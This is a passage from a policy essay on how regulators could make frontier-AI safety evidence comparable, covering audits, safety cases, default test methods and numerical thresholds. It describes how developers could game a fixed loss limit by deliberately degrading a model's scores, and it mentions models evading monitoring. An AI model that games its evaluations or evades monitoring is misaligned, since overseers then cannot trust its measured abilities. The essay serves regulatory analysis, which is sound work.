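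The comparison also requires comparable methods, and GovAI found that tests of biological risk lack them. If every company has its own test, each can claim that its own is state of the art. A bad practice that every company shares would be hard to challenge by comparison, although the Code's definition of state of the art goes beyond common practice.

Most of the evidence belongs to providers, including C's competitors. Under the implementing regulation, C is entitled to the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets removed. C's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full versions under confidentiality terms. If a competitor has told the AI Office about its best tests, these experts might therefore read about them. The regulation lets the Commission withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, but a fine that relies on evidence C's experts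 can't examine would be easier to overturn.

The Office can avoid some of this by producing its own evidence under Article 92. With about 36 evaluators, it could probably examine a few models in depth each year, and it would have to choose them before knowing which companies had set lax limits.

### Legal certainty and self-set standards

If the Commission fined Company C for choosing 80%, the company could reasonably argue, as OpenAI could in California, that it lacked fair notice. It sent its framework to the AI Office before the release, nobody objected, and no published document contained a lower limit. Heavy fines for honest choices could also lead companies to publish vaguer criteria, as SB 53 may already have done.

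EU law gives C only limited protection, though. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), a case about a consultancy fined for helping companies run a cartel, the Court of Justice held that courts may clarify a broad prohibition case by case if the result was reasonably foreseeable. It also held that professionals should take special care to assess their legal risks. C also couldn't rely on the Office's silence, because EU courts protect expectations only when an authority has given precise and unconditional assurances.

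The opposing argument is that a regulator that checks only whether companies follow their own limits would treat C better than B, even though C's model succeeded more than twice as often. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, and that duty would mean little if each provider had the final say on how much mitigation was enough.

The second argument is stronger for corrective measures than for fines. A request to add safeguards applies from then on, so C would know what it had to do before it faced a penalty. A retrospective fine for the original limit would be fair if C had ignored an earlier warning or couldn't give a serious reason for its choice, but harder to defend if experts had disagreed. The Commission's preference for dialogue gives it a chance to issue such warnings. But as long as those dialogues remain confidential, they warn only the company involved, and a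 competitor with the same 80% limit could still plausibly say that nobody had told it the limit was too high.

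## How could evidence be made comparable without fixing the wrong tests?

If the AI Office made every developer run the same tests, a company with an unusually lax limit would stand out. But if those tests missed a danger, every developer would miss it. The possible remedies range from asking developers to disclose their choices to setting one number for all of them. Each settles a different question about how to turn a standard into evidence: what the key term means, what to measure, how to test it, what result passes, and whether the evidence as a whole is enough.

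| Remedy | What it settles | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of judgement calls | Nothing, but outsiders can see each choice | All five choices |
| Common reporting format | Which measurements to report | Test methods and pass marks |
| Safety case | That the developer must argue the whole is enough | How strong the argument has to be |
| Outside audit | Who checks the developer's choices | The criteria, unless someone sets them for the auditor |
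| Acceptable means of compliance | A default test method, sometimes with a pass mark | Whether an alternative is as good |
| Fixed number | What to measure and what result passes | Whether the number still tracks the danger |

### Disclosing judgement calls

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the steps in a model's life where developers must make choices that science can't settle, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Developers would record their decision at each step and the principles behind it, but would be free to decide as they liked. She wants the next revision of the Code to include this, and thinks it is overly optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards.

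One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as successes. This is a choice between overestimating the model and underestimating it. OpenAI disclosed the rule, but the system card doesn't distinguish this choice from a technical one. Another example is OpenAI's decision to rely mainly on Astra's alignment and release the model even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. More research could measure how much less reliable the monitoring had become, but it couldn't determine how much loss is acceptable.

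An entry for refusals might include the scoring rule a company used. If four companies counted refusals as correct and a fifth counted them as wrong, the AI Office could ask the fifth why.

Britain has long used a similar approach in corporate governance, where listed companies must follow a code or explain why they haven't. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud found in 2010 that companies departing from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations. An AI developer could likewise write "based on expert judgement" at every step. The taxonomy would also miss any choice its designers hadn't thought of, although it could at least include a question about which tests a company had considered and dropped.

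### A common reporting format

GovAI's October report makes nine recommendations on biological risk and prioritises five of them. One of the five is for developers to report uplift in a standardised format. The others are to evaluate trusted-access versions, monitor and escalate problems after release, report how well safeguards work, and map each capability threshold to a named response. GovAI presents these as ways to meet the Code's general requirements, though some would need new guidance or a revised Code.

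A format could handle baselines without deciding which one is right. In the earlier invented example, the same model tripled beginners' success rate or raised it by five percentage points, depending on the baseline. If the format required beginners' success rates with 2021 tools, with models already on sale and with the new model, a reader could calculate both figures.

Naming the response to each threshold would help with a different problem, disputes over what a threshold requires. In February, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether a High cyber rating alone required misalignment safeguards. A table listing one response per threshold, with all its conditions, would have narrowed that disagreement.

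Medicine has tried standard reporting on a large scale. Many journals endorse CONSORT, a checklist of what a clinical trial report should contain. A 2012 Cochrane review by Lucy Turner and colleagues, covering more than 16,000 trials, found that these journals generally published more complete reports, but that many reports still left out important details.

Even complete reports are hard to compare when the tests differ. If one company gives beginners two hours and another gives them eight weeks, a reporting format will show the difference but can't correct for it. A format can also become outdated. One designed for chatbots in 2023 would probably have had no field for the number of helper agents, but OpenAI's experts let Astra use up to 64.

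### Safety cases

The *Nimrod Review*, which the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, describes how badly a safety case can go wrong.

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave concluded that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a hot-air duct. The dangerous design had been in the aircraft for years, and the best chance to find it was the safety case, which was prepared under BAE Systems' lead between 2001 and 2005. But the people involved mostly assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so producing the safety case became a paperwork exercise to confirm this.

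According to the review, BAE Systems presented the work as complete although it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". It didn't tell its customer how large these shares were. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without checking it properly.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them short and easy to understand. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", so that authors would look for danger instead of confirming safety. Assurance 2.0's search for "defeaters" has a similar purpose. Neither helps much if the reviewer doesn't read the result, and a frontier developer with a long run of uneventful releases could easily become as complacent as the Nimrod's managers.

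Safety cases are also hard to compare unless they share a structure. AMLAS supplies templates, so a reader can find the same claim in the same place in two documents, but each developer still decides what "sufficient" means.

### Outside audit

Someone other than the developer can check the argument. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

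Level 1, the recommended baseline for frontier AI, reflects the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess particular systems. Level 2, a recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers, gives auditors more access to non-public information and covers risks across the whole company, including those from models it uses only internally. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither Level 3 nor Level 4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

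Auditors could choose their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the company's. Each finding would list the assumptions it depends on, and would lapse when one of them stopped being true. This suits AI better than the three-year certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, because a company may change its model several times a year.

The levels describe how closely an auditor looked, but buyers could mistake them for a measure of how safe the model is. A dangerous model could receive a very thorough audit. Two auditors working at the same level could also apply different criteria to similar models, so auditing alone doesn't make evidence comparable.

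#### Who sets the auditors' criteria

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that publishing more static audit standards is actively harmful, because they multiply, contradict each other and quickly go out of date. They say a standard suited to ChatGPT at its release would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023. By then, people had also built programs such as AutoGPT, which used language models to carry out multi-step plans that earlier audits hadn't tested for.

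They want a permanent board to develop and update the methods. They also want auditors to examine how a company develops its models. For example, a developer could write down its predictions of a model's abilities before training and compare them with the results afterwards. A model that turned out much more capable than predicted would be a warning that the developer didn't understand what it was building.

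Brundage and colleagues recommend a related body, an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Its standards would need final government approval. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. In its 2023 inspections, the board's staff found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board selects many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, these auditors knew that an inspector might check their work, and they had detailed accounting rules, which AI auditors mostly lack.

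#### Evaluators inside companies

Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI.

Even when evaluators have access to evidence, outsiders may not learn what they saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors, which is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR negotiated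 the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, which is a useful minimum for other contracts.

An evaluator working inside a company can also come to share the company's assumptions, a known risk with the Boeing employees who approved designs on the FAA's behalf. And if each evaluator negotiates its own access and redaction terms, the reports will be hard to compare.

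### A default method with room for alternatives

Aviation has a compromise between open goals and compulsory tests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes "acceptable means of compliance", non-binding methods for meeting binding rules. An airline that uses a published method doesn't have to justify it from scratch. If it prefers another method, it must describe it, show that it satisfies the rule and get its national authority's approval before using it. The authority then informs EASA and the other member states about the alternative.

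EASA takes a similar approach in its 2024 concept paper, which gives guidance on machine learning for AI that assists people or works alongside them. The paper pairs objectives with "anticipated" means of compliance. Under Objective LM-04, the developer should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, which are limits on how much worse a model could perform on new data than it did during development. The paper suggests deriving them with statistical learning theory, a branch of mathematics.

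Pai's formula for the aircraft sign detector gives a simple bound. Rearranged, it says that the measured error rate will be within

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true rate, except with probability δ. In an invented example, a model misses 5% of 10,000 independent test images. With δ of one in 1,000, ε is about 1.9 percentage points, so the developer can take the true miss rate to be no higher than about 7%. This holds only if the new images come from the same conditions as the test images. Many other bounds, which start from the model's complexity, are too loose to be useful for large neural networks.

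The objective makes developers provide the same kind of evidence, and the suggested means gives them a starting point. But EASA doesn't set a maximum for the bound, so the developer still has to show that 7% is low enough for its use, as Pai did by working backwards from the severity of a missed sign.

The AI Office could publish a default for cyber tests in the same way. It might specify networks with active defenders, several weeks of running time and a rule for scoring refusals. A developer that preferred its own test could run both tests on an older model and show that its own test revealed at least as much dangerous ability. The AI Act already lets companies use "alternative adequate means" instead of the Code, but the Code mostly describes a process, so companies have no default test to compare an alternative with.

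This approach depends on a regulator that can judge whether an alternative is equivalent to the default. With about 36 evaluators, the AI Office might approve a weak alternative for lack of time to examine it, or reject a good one because the default is easier to defend. Companies might also keep using an outdated default because proposing something better costs money and invites questions.

### Fixed numbers

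A fixed number is the easiest requirement to compare and enforce, as long as it keeps tracking what people care about. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI make its safety thresholds measurable, tied to risk and enforceable by outsiders. Numbers already in use show that this is hard to do well.

#### The computing trigger

SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations determines which models the law covers, not whether those models are safe enough. It rests on the assumption that the most capable models need the most computing.

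There is already evidence against that assumption. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which contains the disclosure, also includes a chart of the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the total includes reinforcement learning. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so Anthropic's figure can be compared with the law's.

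Training one model above the compute threshold makes a company a frontier developer, so the law covers Anthropic even though most of its models fall below the threshold. But the duty to publish a report at release applies only to frontier models. Read literally, the law would let a company skip the report for a highly capable model below the threshold, such as one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

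The gap will grow if training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year (an invented rate), a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, but the legislature would have to make any change. The EU's rule is more flexible because the Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ trigger on other grounds, such as its capabilities.

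Numerical thresholds can also exclude the relevant kind of harm. SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage excluded the Hugging Face incident. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers that a mistake.

#### A limit on pretraining loss

Kaplan was responding to a different proposal for a shared number. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

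Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it doesn't capture improvements from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. The scores below are from Anthropic's internal capabilities index. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the scores for OpenAI's models, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives Claude's.

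| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same | 130, 133 and 140 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data and the capability tests used different settings. Loss can also overstate gains in capability. Radar Digital cites METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, without an equivalent acceleration in measured capabilities.

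Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. A company could obey the limit and end up with a more dangerous model.

#### Gaming a fixed test

According to Kaplan, a developer could easily make its loss look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z.

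Suppose, using invented figures, that one piece of text in 200 contains a Z, and the developer trains the model to give every such piece a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰. Each then adds about 100 to the total loss, which raises the average loss by about 0.5. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, rises by about 65%. The model looks much weaker by this measure than it is, though it has lost only the ability to write one letter. An inspector would notice a missing letter, but a developer could choose something harder to notice.

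Volkswagen did something similar with a laboratory emissions test that regulators had used for years. Its diesel cars contained software that detected the test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. In 2015, US regulators reported that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road.

Companies can also mislead people with scores they obtained honestly. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* describes companies testing models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then claiming broad abilities such as reasoning. A legal pass mark on such tests would give these claims more authority.

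A regulator can make tests harder to game by keeping the questions secret and replacing them often, but this makes scores from different years harder to compare. It can also use several measures at once. Kaplan proposes tracking loss together with the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer would find it harder to manipulate all of these than just one, but someone would have to decide what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.

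The alternatives to numerical requirements can also be gamed, so gaming isn't a decisive argument against numbers. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit is easier to game than they would like, but harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because the limit at least involves a concrete measurement.

### What an open-ended code did in New Zealand

New Zealand's building reforms show the danger of leaving too much open. The Building Act 1991 replaced detailed local rules with a national performance-based code. Walls, for example, had to provide "adequate resistance" to moisture from outside. Builders could follow a published acceptable solution or propose an alternative, and either the local council or a private certifier checked their plans and work.

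Over the next decade, builders put up thousands of houses with plaster-like cladding, narrow eaves and no drainage gap behind the cladding. Rain got in and the frames rotted. In 2009, the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), the political scientist Peter May put much of the blame for the crisis on weak accountability. The regime gave builders and certifiers more freedom without making sure that anyone answered for the result. A system with a default method and room for alternatives can fail in this way. A builder could propose an unfamiliar cladding as an alternative, and a certifier competing for business could accept it on thin evidence.

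Precise rules were also at fault, because a timber standard had allowed builders to use untreated frames, which rot much faster once wet.

New Zealand kept its performance-based code but was more specific about how to comply with it. A new Building Act in 2004 introduced licensing for builders and accreditation for the bodies that approve building work. The revised acceptable solution for moisture scores each wall on six features, including its exposure to wind and the width of the eaves. A higher score calls for more protective cladding, and a wall that scores above 20 needs its own design. Two inspectors can therefore start from the same scoring method without requiring the same wall on every house.

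"Appropriate level of accuracy" is about as vague as "adequate resistance". New Zealand eventually had thousands of rotting houses to learn from. A regulator could likewise learn from AI systems that fail often and visibly, such as exam-scoring software, but it can't wait for a comparable record of failures before setting requirements for catastrophic risks.

### What current proposals would do

Three bills in the US Congress would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

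| Proposal | Who tests or checks | Standards and powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government-set standards and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
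| Amodei's plan | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Mandatory risk assessments and government power to block risky training |

All four rely on outside checking, but only the SAFE AI Act clearly moves the choice of standards from developers to the government. Officials writing those standards would face the same five choices developers face now. They would have some time, since most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this a very long wait given the pace of AI. However, the bill would allow emergency orders to halt development almost immediately.

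Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have no binding federal safety standard to apply, so they would presumably rely on company frameworks or their own criteria. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to report potential hazards that verifiers found, with a penalty of $1 million per violation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes the trade group NetChoice, which objected that the audits could expose trade secrets.

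Private verifiers may not be the best choice for an industry with so few developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a policy blueprint, suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones. It also warns that a requirement to evaluate models before release is only as strong as the evaluating agency's capacity to keep up.

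Some developers will need auditors before anyone has agreed how to judge those auditors. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. De Boer reports in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that California has passed laws to certify independent AI auditors, but the state's registry doesn't have to be fully operating until January 2029.

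None of these plans seems to focus on a common reporting format or a taxonomy of judgement calls, though a new regulator could introduce either. Either would cost less than employing a corps of auditors and would make the auditors' work easier.

### The case for leaving developers discretion

Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 addresses this by leaving developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. The evidence should then help legislators write better rules.

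Astra strongly supports this argument. In 2024, a regulator could reasonably have fixed a cyber test that used known software flaws and a one-day time limit. By 2026, Astra would have earned credit on that test for flaws it might have remembered, and the time limit would have cut off its attack on a browser, which took 29 hours. OpenAI's experts could change the targets and let the model keep working because no rule prevented them. The company also used its discretion to treat Astra as possibly Critical on 7 August, before it had proof.

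A compulsory test can also weaken a developer's sense of responsibility, as with the owner who followed the rule about the cliff-edge rail. A company that discovers a new danger could say that its model passed every test the law required. Different tests can also catch different dangers, so requiring every developer to run the same ones could leave some dangers undetected.

These are good reasons not to fix test methods while the science is changing quickly. They are much weaker reasons for letting companies choose their own reporting formats, because a regulator that can't compare results from different methods won't learn which methods work best. They also have little bearing on how much risk is acceptable, since companies' technical knowledge gives them no special authority on that question.

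The approach also needs a verifier. SB 53 does not give any state agency a power like the AI Office's to demand access to a model and test it. California may be moving away from so much discretion. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.
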